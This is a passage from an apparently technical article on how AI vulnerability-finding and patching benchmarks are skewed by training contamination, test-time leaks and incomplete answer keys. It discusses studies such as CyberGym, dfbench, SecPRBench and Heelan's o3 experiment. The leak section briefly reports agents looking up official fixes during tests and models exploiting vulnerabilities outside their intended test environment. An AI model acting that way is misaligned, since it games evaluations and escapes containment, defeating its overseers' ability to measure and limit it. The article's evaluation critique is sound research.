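| Model | Precision, open | Precision, closed | Recall, open | Recall, closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 22% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 76% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 43% | 42% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 46% |

On average, precision fell from 56% to 34%, recall from 67% to 45%, and F1 by about 20 percentage points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now far out of date, so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

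### Other explanations for the gap

Dozono and colleagues call these results strong evidence that contamination inflates scores. The gap is clear, but its cause is much less certain, because the two sets differ in more than whether the code was public.

All 35 closed-source cases come from one program, Teamscale, which one team wrote in a fairly consistent style. If its code is unusually hard to analyse, every case will be affected. A significance test can show that scores on Teamscale differ from scores on these open-source projects, but not that closed-source programs in general would give the same result. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Teamscale's bugs could be unusually complex.

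The mix of bugs differs too. Dozono and colleagues classed the bugs as access control or injection (where the program treats a user's text as commands or code). Access control accounts for 46 of the 100 open-source cases but 25 of the 35 closed-source ones. This can't by itself explain the drop, because the models were better at access control bugs on the open-source set. Average recall on that set would rise from 67% to about 70% with Teamscale's mix.

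But the classes are broad, and this matters more. All 46 open-source access control bugs are path traversals, which let a user reach files outside the permitted folder. CQSE's tracker did not assign such specific types, so the Teamscale class may include different flaws, such as missing permission checks. F1 fell by an average of 27 points for access control and 16 for injection. GPT-4o's F1 for injection was even slightly higher on Teamscale, at 67% compared with 63%, although Teamscale had only ten injection bugs.

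It is hard to see why memory would help GPT-4o so much with path traversal and not at all with the access control bugs in Teamscale. The pattern is less surprising if path traversal is just easier to spot. Dozono and colleagues take it as a sign that the effects of contamination vary between types of bug, which is also possible.

The fixes may also differ in size. A finding needs to name only one of the changed methods, so a fix that changes ten methods is easier to match than a fix that changes one. And a publicly reported bug with a CVE number may be more conspicuous than one that a company's own staff recorded in a tracker. Contamination probably contributes to the gap, but these results can't show how much.

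### Bugs from before and after the cutoff

Comparing older and newer bugs in open-source projects avoids some of these problems, because both groups come from similar code. If memory helps, a model should do better on bugs that became public before its training cutoff.

Dozono and colleagues tried this with their open-source set, comparing 81 CVEs from before 2023 with 19 from 2023 onwards. All five models had a lower F1 on the newer group, by 5 to 26 points. The only statistically significant differences were in GPT-4o's recall and in o3-mini's recall and F1. Each of the 19 newer CVEs changes recall by more than five points, and Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

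The dates are a more serious problem. The models' cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024, but 18 of the 19 newer CVEs date from 2023. All 18 were public before the cutoffs of the two Claude models, in April and October 2024, and most of 2023 also falls before the cutoffs of the other three. The split therefore compares older public bugs with more recent ones that were also public, though perhaps less had been written about them.

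SecPRBench allows a better comparison for five of its models. Yang and colleagues compared recall on bugs fixed before and after each model's stated cutoff. They kept only combinations of project and bug class that occur in both periods, and gave each combination the same weight in each, in case the later bugs came from harder projects.

| Model | Cutoff | Cases before / after | Change in recall, in points | 95% interval |
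| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 121 / 75 | −9.6 | −22.0 to +2.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | January 2026 | 121 / 75 | −9.7 | −22.4 to +2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 136 / 74 | −7.3 | −17.6 to +3.1 |
| GPT-6 sol | April 2026 | 136 / 41 | +2.6 | −5.7 to +11.1 |
| GPT-6 luna | May 2026 | 104 / 28 | −6.5 | −26.5 to +13.9 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the models shows a clear effect, but most of the intervals also include large drops. The intervals for Sonnet 5 and MiniMax M3 include a drop of 22 points, about as large as the average gap in recall between open-source and closed-source code in the Munich study. Four of the five estimates are negative, which hints at a small effect, but they are not independent evidence because the models were tested on many of the same bugs. The estimate for GPT-6 sol, the strongest of the five models, is slightly positive.

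The comparison isn't possible for three of the four top models. There are no later fixes to compare for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6, and GLM 5.3 has no documented cutoff. Yang and colleagues also point out that the date of a fix can't show whether the fix was in the training data.

The samples in CyberGym are larger, but its main task is reproduction. Wang and colleagues compared four models on at least 1,365 earlier bugs and between 88 and 142 later ones:

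| Model | Success before the cutoff | Success after the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Three of the four models did slightly better on the later bugs, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. GPT-4.1 had the largest difference. It solved 8 of the 142 later tasks, but would have solved about 14 at its earlier rate.

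This is reassuring about reproducing bugs, but it applies poorly to finding them. In reproduction, the agent already has a description of the bug, so remembering the advisory would add little. The agent still needs an input that triggers the bug, and Wang and colleagues argue that the reasoning needed to produce one is not publicly available for training.

CyberGym also tested GPT-4.1 without the descriptions, which is closer to finding a bug. The model triggered the listed bug in 3.5% of all tasks and in 5 of the 142 later ones, also 3.5%. This is the paper's most direct evidence that memory isn't needed, but with only five successes, the true rate for later bugs could easily be half or twice as high.

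Two smaller comparisons had similar results. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce known bugs in the Linux kernel. It compares 58 cases from before the model's cutoff with 42 from after it and reports that success did not depend on the cutoff. *SEC-bench* (2025) compares 15 earlier and 15 later cases for two models. On patching, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher on the later cases, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 6.7 points lower. With 15 cases in each group, 6.7 points is a single case, so this comparison provides almost no evidence either way.

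Wu and colleagues cite CyberGym and BountyBench as recent security benchmarks with limited cutoff effects. This is a fair summary of the published results, but those results are a weak reason to ignore contamination in tests of bug finding. CyberGym mainly measures whether a model can reproduce a known bug. BountyBench has only 40 vulnerabilities, and Zhang and colleagues chose mostly recent ones, with 85% disclosed in 2024 or 2025. With so few cases, a split by date could reveal only a very large effect.

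Even a large comparison of scores before and after the training cutoff can mislead in either direction. If later bugs are harder to find, perhaps because people had already found the easy ones, scores will fall after the cutoff even if the model memorized nothing. If later code reuses older code, or someone discussed a bug publicly before it was fixed, the model may know some of the supposedly unseen answers, which would shrink the difference in scores.

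### A score of 97.3% on patching

Near-perfect scores on public bugs also raise suspicion. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 300 tasks from SEC-bench, and it passed 97.3% of them. These are patching tasks, so the agent doesn't have to discover that there is a bug. It receives a crash report and an input that triggers the bug, and has to change the code so that the crash stops.

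Shen and colleagues worried that the agents were reproducing the developers' patches from memory, so they built a similarity measure that compares the changed lines and the surrounding code while ignoring comments and the wording of error messages. On average, 25% of the patches from three agents were extremely similar to the developers' patches. The figure was 11% when the same models worked without an agent, saw only the vulnerable code and couldn't run anything.

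In one pair of patches for OpenEXR, an image library, the agent added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place, with a different error message. The agent may have remembered the developers' patch, but security fixes are often only a few lines long, and two competent programmers could easily add the same check. The rise from 11% to 25% is also ambiguous. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents gather more context, which helps the model recall the patch. But the agents also had the crash report and could test their work, so they may have been better at finding the right fix.

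A later result in the same paper suggests that memorization wasn't the main reason for the 97.3%. PatchBench moves old bugs into newer versions of their projects and alters the nearby code, so that a memorized patch no longer fits. On its 213 tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still stopped the original crash 97.2% of the time.

Its score fell to 59.2% only when Shen and colleagues also required the patch to handle other inputs that trigger the bug and preserve the program's normal behaviour. The two task sets contain different bugs, and a model could still remember the general idea of a fix whose exact text no longer applies. But the near-identical pass rates suggest that lenient checking raised the original score more than memory did.

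### How contamination affects precision

People usually discuss contamination as a problem for recall, because a model that remembers a listed bug is more likely to report it. The same memory also raises measured precision, because the answer key contains the public bugs and findings that come from memory are therefore the most likely to match it.

The earlier example had 10 listed bugs and a system that returned 20 findings, of which 6 matched. Suppose the model remembers two of the bugs it would otherwise have missed. It might add them to its report, or it might also become more selective and leave out some of its guesses:

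| Case | Findings | Matched | Measured recall | Measured precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without memory | 20 | 6 | 60% | 30% |
| Two remembered bugs added | 22 | 8 | 80% | 36% |
| Two added, eight guesses left out | 14 | 8 | 80% | 57% |

Adding the two bugs raises precision only a little. Leaving out guesses raises it much more, and a model might well leave them out if it can reproduce the code's known bugs from its training data.

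The figures from Dozono and colleagues fit this pattern. On the 100 open-source cases, GPT-4o's recall and precision imply 76 matched findings and about 38 unmatched ones, or 0.38 unmatched findings per case. On the 35 Teamscale cases, they imply 20 matched and about 24 unmatched, or 0.69 per case. At the open-source rate of unmatched findings, GPT-4o's precision on Teamscale would have been about 60% instead of 45%, so the extra unmatched findings account for most of the drop from 67%. The other four models also produced more unmatched findings per case on Teamscale.

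Contamination would produce this result if the models identified the known bug directly in familiar code and guessed more in unfamiliar code. But Teamscale's files might also contain more harmless code that looks suspicious, or more real bugs that nobody at CQSE had listed, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

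## Keeping the answer out of the test

A system may learn the answer to a test case during training (training contamination), or the answer may be available to it during the test (a test-time leak). Evaluators guard against contamination by choosing recent bugs or keeping their test cases private, and against leaks by removing the repository's history and blocking the network.

### Recent bugs

If a model's training data ends in January, it can't include an advisory first published in March. N-Day-Bench, a monthly test from Winfunc Research, relies on this. (An N-day is a vulnerability that has been public for some number of days.) Each month Winfunc draws new cases from GitHub's advisory database and gives the models the code from the last commit before the patch. According to the blog AI Beat, the test uses only vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's cutoff.

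An advisory is often not the first public sign of a bug. Aqua Security's *50 shades of vulnerabilities uncovering flaws in open source vulnerability disclosures* describes bugs whose details, and sometimes fix commits, were visible on GitHub before any official release. GitHub's review of advisories can add to the delay. Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* reports that GitHub reviewed 95% of advisories from its own repositories within five days of publication, compared with 78% of those imported from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. Review of the imported advisories often took weeks. An evaluator who goes by the review date could therefore treat a bug as new when it has been public for some time.

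Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, also point out that filtering tests by CVE date assumes nobody published research or an exploit before the CVE entry appeared. That assumption is false by definition for zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists.

Gaps of a few days or weeks matter only for bugs disclosed soon after the cutoff. A bug that people had discussed for a year before its disclosure is a bigger problem, because the advisory's date would not reveal the earlier discussion.

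Date filters also stop working as newer models are trained on later data. VulnGym's newest advisories are from April 2026, two months before the training data of Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 ends, so every VulnGym case predates those models' cutoffs. Drawing new cases each month solves this, but it leaves few cases in each run. Winfunc scanned 1,000 advisories for N-Day-Bench's April run and accepted 47. AI Beat lists GPT-5.4 first with a score of 83.9, followed by GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 80, Kimi K2.5 at 77.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro last at 68.5.

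With 47 cases, each one is worth about two points. GPT-5.4's lead of about four points, which AI Beat calls meaningful, could come from fewer than two cases. None of the scores corresponds to a whole number of cases, so the scoring probably gives partial credit. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean the model found 80% of the bugs. Combining cases from several months would give steadier results, but a newer model may have trained on the earlier ones.

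Commenters on the forum Hacker News pointed out that N-Day-Bench had no false-positive rate because it never tested models on code without vulnerabilities. Its creator agreed this was an important gap and promised to address it in a later run. Winfunc also rejected 953 of the 1,000 advisories, and if it rejected some kinds of bugs more often than others, the scores are based on an unrepresentative set of bugs.

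### Knowing the project without knowing the bug

A model that has never seen a bug may still be familiar with the project. *CVE-Factory* (2026) introduces LiveCVEBench, a continuously updated test of patching. Models did worse on vulnerabilities from after their own release. Qwen3-Coder, for example, needed 10.3 steps to reach its first successful edit on the newer vulnerabilities, compared with 6.4 on the older ones. *CVE-Factory* attributes the difference mainly to familiarity with the repositories, which helps a model find the faulty code even if it hasn't memorized the patch.

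Harder bugs in the newer group would also slow a model down, so the explanation is plausible but not settled. If it is right, a date filter does not remove this advantage when a new bug is found in an old, well-known project. Test sets tend to favour such projects, as VulnGym does with its star requirement, so a high score on these test sets may overstate how well the same system would do on a company's private code.

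Happe and Cito note that restricting a test to recent bugs also excludes older techniques that still matter because corporate networks often contain old protocols and services. They recommend randomizing the names and file paths in each copy of a test and adding canaries, distinctive strings that help people detect whether a model has trained on the test's files.

These measures suit purpose-built test systems better than real repositories. A canary can mark the evaluator's own files, but the fix commit and advisory were already published without one. Renaming things in a famous program might not disguise it, since its structure and comments would still be recognisable.

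### Private test cases

Another approach is to keep the scored cases private, as the security company depthfirst does with dfbench. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes 253 examples, each consisting of a main repository at one commit, with 910 vulnerabilities in total. The median repository has 2,169 files, so the agents usually have many files to search.

Because dfbench is private, its answer key stays out of future training data and developers have a harder time tuning their systems to its cases. But depthfirst built the examples from publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source projects, so a model's training data could include the advisory for every example even if it doesn't include dfbench.

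To check for memorization, depthfirst ran all the examples on frontier models. It removed an example if an agent cited a CVE number or identified a vulnerability without reading the file that contained its root cause.

Both are reasonable warning signs, but a model can remember a bug without showing either. In the earlier zip library example, the system that remembered the advisory would pass the audit if it opened the right file and left out the CVE number. It would probably open the file anyway to check the details for its report. It might even have remembered which file to open, and the record of its actions would look like a quick, competent search.

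The audit also depends on which models depthfirst ran. A later model, trained on more recent data, may have memorized bugs that the earlier ones had not. The results chart includes models such as GPT-6 Sol that the accompanying text never discusses, and depthfirst does not say whether it repeats the audit when it adds a model.

The rules can remove good cases too. An agent might cite a CVE number because the code resembles a bug in another project, and a test should reward that kind of general knowledge. It might also work out from the surrounding code that a check must be missing in a file it hasn't opened. Models are most likely to remember famous bugs, so the audit probably leaves the set with a larger share of obscure ones. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because depthfirst does not report how many examples it removed.

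### What outsiders lose

A private answer key can contain errors that outsiders can't find. When depthfirst's researchers reviewed unexpected findings, they discovered missing vulnerabilities, duplicate findings, mistakes by the evaluator, and examples whose correct label changed after they examined the project's threat model (its account of which attacks it tries to prevent). To its credit, depthfirst looked for these errors and reported finding them. But readers can't check how many remain, and one of the ranked systems, dfs-large1, is depthfirst's own.

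Outsiders can check a public benchmark. OpenAI and Paradigm released EVMBench openly. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), reviewed it and criticised the underlying data for including disputed and invalid issues. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in this criticism, but anyone can check the entries.

N-Day-Bench is also open, and anyone can browse the full record of what each model did. This is less risky for a monthly test than for dfbench, because the monthly test's cases will soon be too old to use on new models.

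### Test-time leaks

If an evaluator downloads a current copy of a repository and switches it to the vulnerable commit, the download usually still contains the later commits, including the fix. Older commits can also reveal the answer when the bug is a regression, meaning that it returned after the developers had fixed it once.

Network access creates a similar problem, because search engines index public advisories within hours. The model could also find the answer in the evaluator's own files, which have to include the answer key and often include the developers' patch.

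Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, surveyed 13 benchmarks and data sets used to evaluate patching. Ten work with whole repositories, and six of those, including ARVO and SEC-bench, keep the full history. The other four remove at least part of it. None of the 13 blocks the network, though a few give the agent no tool for going online.

The survey covers patching and general bug repair, so it can't show how common these leaks are in tests of bug finding. An agent asked to patch a bug receives a description of it, so it knows what to look up. An agent searching for unknown bugs starts with less information, but a list of the project's recent advisories would reveal many of the bugs it is being tested on.

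Evaluators of both tasks report quite different restrictions:

| Test | Task | Repository history | Internet access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dfbench | Finding bugs | Limited to the tested commit | Off |
| SecPRBench | Finding bugs in a code change | None | None |
| Le and colleagues' own set | Patching | Replaced by a single commit | Web tools off |
| PatchAgent | Patching | Removed from one of two copies of the code | No web tools, but network not blocked |
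| SWE-bench | General bug fixing | Cleaned thoroughly for Python, less so for other languages | Depends on the agent software |
| SEC-bench | Patching | Complete | Outbound connections allowed |

Shen and colleagues found more near-copies of the developers' patches when models worked as agents, and the entry for SEC-bench suggests another reason why. SEC-bench leaves the history and network access in place. If Shen and colleagues ran the tasks that way, some of the extra near-copies could come from leaks during the test rather than from memory.

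Le and colleagues estimate that leaving the evaluator's files readable affected about 5% of cases in one full run of their 112 bugs. The top four models in SecPRBench are about four points apart, so even a leak that small could change their order if some models used it more than others.

To prevent this kind of leak, Le and colleagues recommend storing the agent's files separately from the evaluator's and letting the agent read only its own. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a set of 95 CVEs in eight repositories, applies the same idea to its case descriptions by separating the fields that the tool may see from those reserved for scoring. It deliberately gives the tool a hint about which files are vulnerable and discloses this openly, so readers know that the score measures analysis of the right files rather than a search of the whole repository.

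### What the restrictions cost

Developers consult a project's history to understand why the code looks the way it does, and Le and colleagues call this a perfectly reasonable strategy for an agent. A system tested without the history may therefore do worse than it would in practice, where the history is available and no fix exists yet.

Blocking the network can also make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its skill, because it may be unable to install the libraries that a program needs to run. An evaluator can install everything beforehand, but that takes work for each project.

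Some evaluators restrict the agent's tools instead. In *cve bench*, a patching test, agents can't use a shell, because the developer thought it would be too hard to stop them from using one to find reference solutions. The developer admits that this may handicap some models. It also makes the test less informative about systems that people would normally use with a shell.

Le and colleagues consider removing a search tool insufficient on its own, because an agent that can run commands can still reach the network. Barriers also have to hold against systems that are good at finding security flaws. depthfirst mentions an incident at OpenAI in which models working on an exploitation test found and exploited vulnerabilities outside the intended environment.

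### Removing suspect attempts afterwards

Evaluators can also search the records for leaks after the test and exclude the affected attempts. The password-manager company 1Password did this in a study of patching, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026. They chose recent vulnerabilities so that the fixes were unlikely to be in the training data.

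In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the agents were not allowed to use the developers' patches. A separate step then checked the record of each attempt and flagged attempts in which the agent had tried to look up the official fix. This removed 400 of 6,480 attempts, or about 6%. Of the remaining 6,080, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without introducing a new one or wrongly changing the program's behaviour.

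Mierczuk and colleagues say that lookups tend to inflate the rate of clean fixes, but the effect on the overall result can't have been large. Even if all 400 flagged attempts had produced clean fixes, including them would have raised the rate only to about 31%. The effect on a single vulnerability could have been much larger, since each had 1,080 attempts and the flagged ones may not have been spread evenly.

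In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a critical review of the study. Wheeler summarises its findings in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an OpenSSF guide. Some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test the work, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. By Trail of Bits' count, which also left out cases where the agent appeared to have used the official fix, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

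Since both counts exclude suspected lookups, test-time leaks are unlikely to explain the gap between 26% and 86%. Most of the gap probably comes from how success is defined. A patch can block one exploit while leaving other routes to the bug open or breaking something else, and Wheeler notes that, according to the review itself, 86% is far too generous as a measure of full repair.

Trail of Bits had a conflict of interest in reviewing the 1Password paper. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme whose patches the paper criticises. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, is as critical of the paper as the company is, mainly for its errors and its neglect of earlier research.

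Excluding attempts after the test works only if there is a record of what the AI did, and someone has to decide what counts as a lookup. 1Password's released data includes the 400 flagged attempts, so other researchers can apply a stricter or looser rule.

Excluding attempts in which the agent looked for the official fix can also bias the score in a way that blocking access does not. If agents look for the fix mostly when they are stuck, exclusion removes many attempts that would otherwise have failed, so the success rate among the rest is higher than it would be if agents couldn't look anything up.

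## Real bugs missing from the answer key

Even if no answer leaks into a test, the answer key may be incomplete. An unlisted bug is a real vulnerability in the snapshot that the key omits. A system that reports one has done what a security auditor would want, but its finding matches no entry in the key.

If snapshots contain real bugs missing from the answer key, and capable systems report some of them, then a scorer that counts every unmatched finding as a false positive penalizes those systems for correct findings. The penalty follows from the formula for precision, but the two premises need evidence.

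### How a real bug stays off the list

A key built from published fixes lists a vulnerability only after someone has found it, the developers have fixed it and published an advisory, and the evaluator has collected that advisory. A real bug can be missing for four reasons:

- Nobody has discovered it yet.
- Someone has reported it, but the developers have not fixed it.
- The developers have fixed it without publishing an advisory.
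- The advisory appeared after the evaluator froze the key.

Bugs can go undiscovered for decades. CVE-2026-8932 entered curl in a March 2001 release, more than 25 years before anyone reported it, according to curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. Even the twentieth bug on his list of curl's longest-lasting vulnerabilities was over 20 years old when someone found it. Almost any curl snapshot from those years therefore contains bugs that an answer key written at the time could not have listed.

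Other bugs are known but have no fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% still had no patch 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of Python packages in which developers fixed about 41% of 1,396 reported vulnerabilities only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. An answer key built from fix commits omits such bugs until developers fix them, even though the bugs are already public.

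A fix can also come without an advisory. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026 the projects had adopted 97 fixes, but only 88 findings had become published advisories, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. If each fix dealt with a different finding, at least nine fixed vulnerabilities had no advisory then, though some may have received one later.

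Late disclosure matters most in projects where people are finding bugs quickly. OpenClaw, the agent program that Zhang and colleagues used, had 602 advisories in 15 weeks. A snapshot of the code from the first of those weeks probably contains many of the bugs that later advisories describe, but an answer key that lists only the advisory behind each test case omits them.

The key records only what people have found and published, and nobody has certified the rest of the repository, so absence from the key is not evidence that code is safe. Even a careful review would be limited evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports a case from the security company Forescout in which AI found a vulnerability that the company's researchers had missed when they analysed the same code by hand.

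### How a frozen key ages

It is hard to establish exactly when a vulnerability entered a program, but the average lifetime of many vulnerabilities is easier to estimate. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated this average for large open-source projects. It was about four years overall, about two for Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

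Other estimates are similar. *Security bug lifetime* (kees, 2016) cites Jon Corbet's 2010 analysis of the Linux kernel, in which security bugs went unnoticed for roughly five years on average. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives average lifespans of 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the package ecosystem. All these averages leave out undiscovered bugs, so they probably understate how long vulnerabilities last.

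Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, a bug that has survived for ten years is as likely to end its life in the next year as one that developers introduced last week. If the average lifetime is L years, the share of a snapshot's bugs that developers fix within t years is 1 − e^(−t/L). With the three published averages, this gives:

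| Average lifetime | Fixed within a month | Within a year | Within four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years (Chromium) | 4% | 39% | 86% |
| 4 years (overall) | 2% | 22% | 63% |
| 7 years (OpenSSL) | 1% | 13% | 44% |

The percentages are rough, because the distribution is only approximate and the averages date from before AI tools were finding many bugs. But they show that a new snapshot's list of fixed bugs is missing most of the bugs it will eventually include. If the average bug lasts four years, more than three-quarters of the bugs that people will eventually fix are still unfixed a year after the snapshot.

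Evaluators prefer recent bugs as their main defence against training contamination, because models are less likely to have trained on the answers. But more of the real bugs in a recent snapshot are missing from the answer key, because there has been less time to find and list them. An older snapshot can have a fuller key if the evaluator keeps adding later advisories that apply to it, but models are more likely to have trained on those answers.

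In 2026, AI tools made answer keys go out of date faster. curl had published 188 CVEs in its history up to May. In a later post, Stenberg (2026) counted 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed so far that year, some of which are among the 188. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that the number waiting for announcement rose from 13 to 18 in one week in June. A curl key frozen at the end of 2025 would contain none of the bugs confirmed in 2026, although many must have been in the code by then.

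The increase goes well beyond curl. The security firm VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in its report on the first half of 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Anthropic now runs a service that periodically rescans important open-source projects, and curl joined it in the autumn (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

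People are finding bugs that would otherwise have stayed hidden for years. Adding these bugs to the answer key would improve it, but a key that isn't updated gets worse as discovery speeds up.

### A benchmark that found a second bug

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had found a vulnerability there by hand, CVE-2025-37778, and wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, he explains that he gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. He told the model which type of bug to look for and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

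o3 found the known bug in 8 of the 100 runs. Heelan counts another 66 runs in which it reported no bug, and 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly off or a few runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known bug only once. But the other reports included a description of a similar bug that Heelan had not known about, in a different part of the code. The bug was real and was assigned CVE-2025-37899.

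Heelan's answer key had one entry. A program scoring the reports against that key would have marked the report of the new bug as a false positive, along with all the reports that really were wrong. The report counted as a discovery only because someone who knew the code well read it.

The new report also made him realise that the fix he had proposed for the known bug, CVE-2025-37778, was incomplete. He went back to the reports from the first experiment and saw that o3 had made the same mistake in some of them, but in others had recognised why that fix would not be enough. A scorer checking only for the known bug would have missed this difference.

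We can't infer how often unmatched findings are real from this one case, especially since people write about such cases because they are remarkable. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, roughly equivalent to two useful reports in 100 runs, so someone had to read many bad reports to find the new bug.

### Unexpected crashes in CyberGym

CyberGym produced the same effect on a larger scale. To count as a reproduction of the listed bug, an agent's input must crash the unpatched snapshot but not the patched one. Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs, across 60 projects, that crashed both, so they all counted as failures.

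Many of these inputs had triggered something other than the listed bug. When the researchers ran all 759 on the latest versions of the programs, 35 still caused a crash. They examined these by hand, removed duplicates and found nine vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. The nine had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

Another group of inputs revealed errors in the key. In 18 cases, across 15 projects, the agent had triggered the listed bug, but the developers' original patch had not fully repaired it. The crash on the patched version was therefore the fault of the patch, yet the agent lost the credit. Wang and colleagues replaced the patched versions in these cases with the first ones that fully fixed the bug. (The paper's introduction gives ten new vulnerabilities and 17 incomplete patches. The figure of nine fits its stated total of 34 new vulnerabilities.)

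The other 724 inputs no longer crashed the latest versions. Some belong to the incomplete patches and many are probably duplicates, but others probably triggered real bugs that developers fixed later. Those bugs were in the snapshot but missing from that task's answer key, though they were no longer new by the time of the study. Wang and colleagues do not report how many distinct bugs there were.

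An earlier version of the paper counted both reproducing the listed bug and triggering any vulnerability in the patched version as successes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands agent reproduced the listed bug in 11.9% of tasks and triggered a vulnerability in the patched version in 2.2%. The final version gives credit only for the listed bug.

The stricter rule is reasonable for reproduction, because the agent has a description of the bug it should trigger. It is harder to defend for the variant without descriptions, where the agent may look for any vulnerability but gets credit only for the listed one. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% on that variant, not counting any other real bugs it may have found that the patch didn't fix.

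Wang and colleagues also ran two models, without an answer key, on the latest versions of 431 projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tests. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. The researchers confirmed 7 new vulnerabilities found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. Both models found 4 of these, so there were 25 in all. The nine from the main evaluation bring the total to 34.

Developers had patched 10 of the 34 vulnerabilities by publication, and only four had CVE numbers. An answer key built from fixes or CVE entries would therefore still have lacked most of them, even after the researchers had reported them.

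### Three models with different lists

A comparison by Echo, a company that sells secured open-source software, suggests that AI systems don't all find the same bugs, so running a few of them may not be enough to complete an answer key. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), a press release from Echo, describes how the company ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used projects with the same search framework.

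The models returned 446 findings. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo then removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives, leaving 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

The 121 are candidates, and no maintainer's verdict on them is public. Echo has not named the projects because it is still disclosing the issues to their developers. It tried to exploit the 55 findings that the models had rated High or Critical. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 kept a High rating, 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 did not work. By Echo's test, 42 of the 55 therefore described real bugs, but the exploits for that test were written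 by GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared.

The lack of overlap is also weaker evidence of differences between models than it looks, because each model ran only once on each project, as Smith notes. o3 found Heelan's known bug in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, a second run of the same model would usually miss a bug that the first one found. Without repeated runs, Echo's figures can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. Echo also sells a product that searches for vulnerabilities with several models, so it benefits from the conclusion that one model is not enough.

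Whether the lists differ because of the models or because of chance, one search finds only some of the bugs, which is a problem for answer keys. Agreement between models isn't a good substitute for a key either. All three models had flagged eight of the original findings, but only one of those passed Echo's filtering.

*Beyond Fable*, from SRLabs, another security company, describes a similar pattern across two codebases. Four models together reported 53 categories of vulnerability, but only two categories appeared in all four models' findings. SRLabs had not checked whether the findings were real, and one model ran on only one of the codebases, which would have reduced the overlap.

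CyberGym's results are more reliable on this point because every success is a reproducible crash. In one comparison, the best of 11 models reproduced 17.9% of the listed bugs, and all 11 combined reproduced 27.2%.

### Six more bugs in curl

On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that curl had three CVEs waiting for the next release. He added that Mythos could not find any more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, then ran it on curl and submitted 29 reports.

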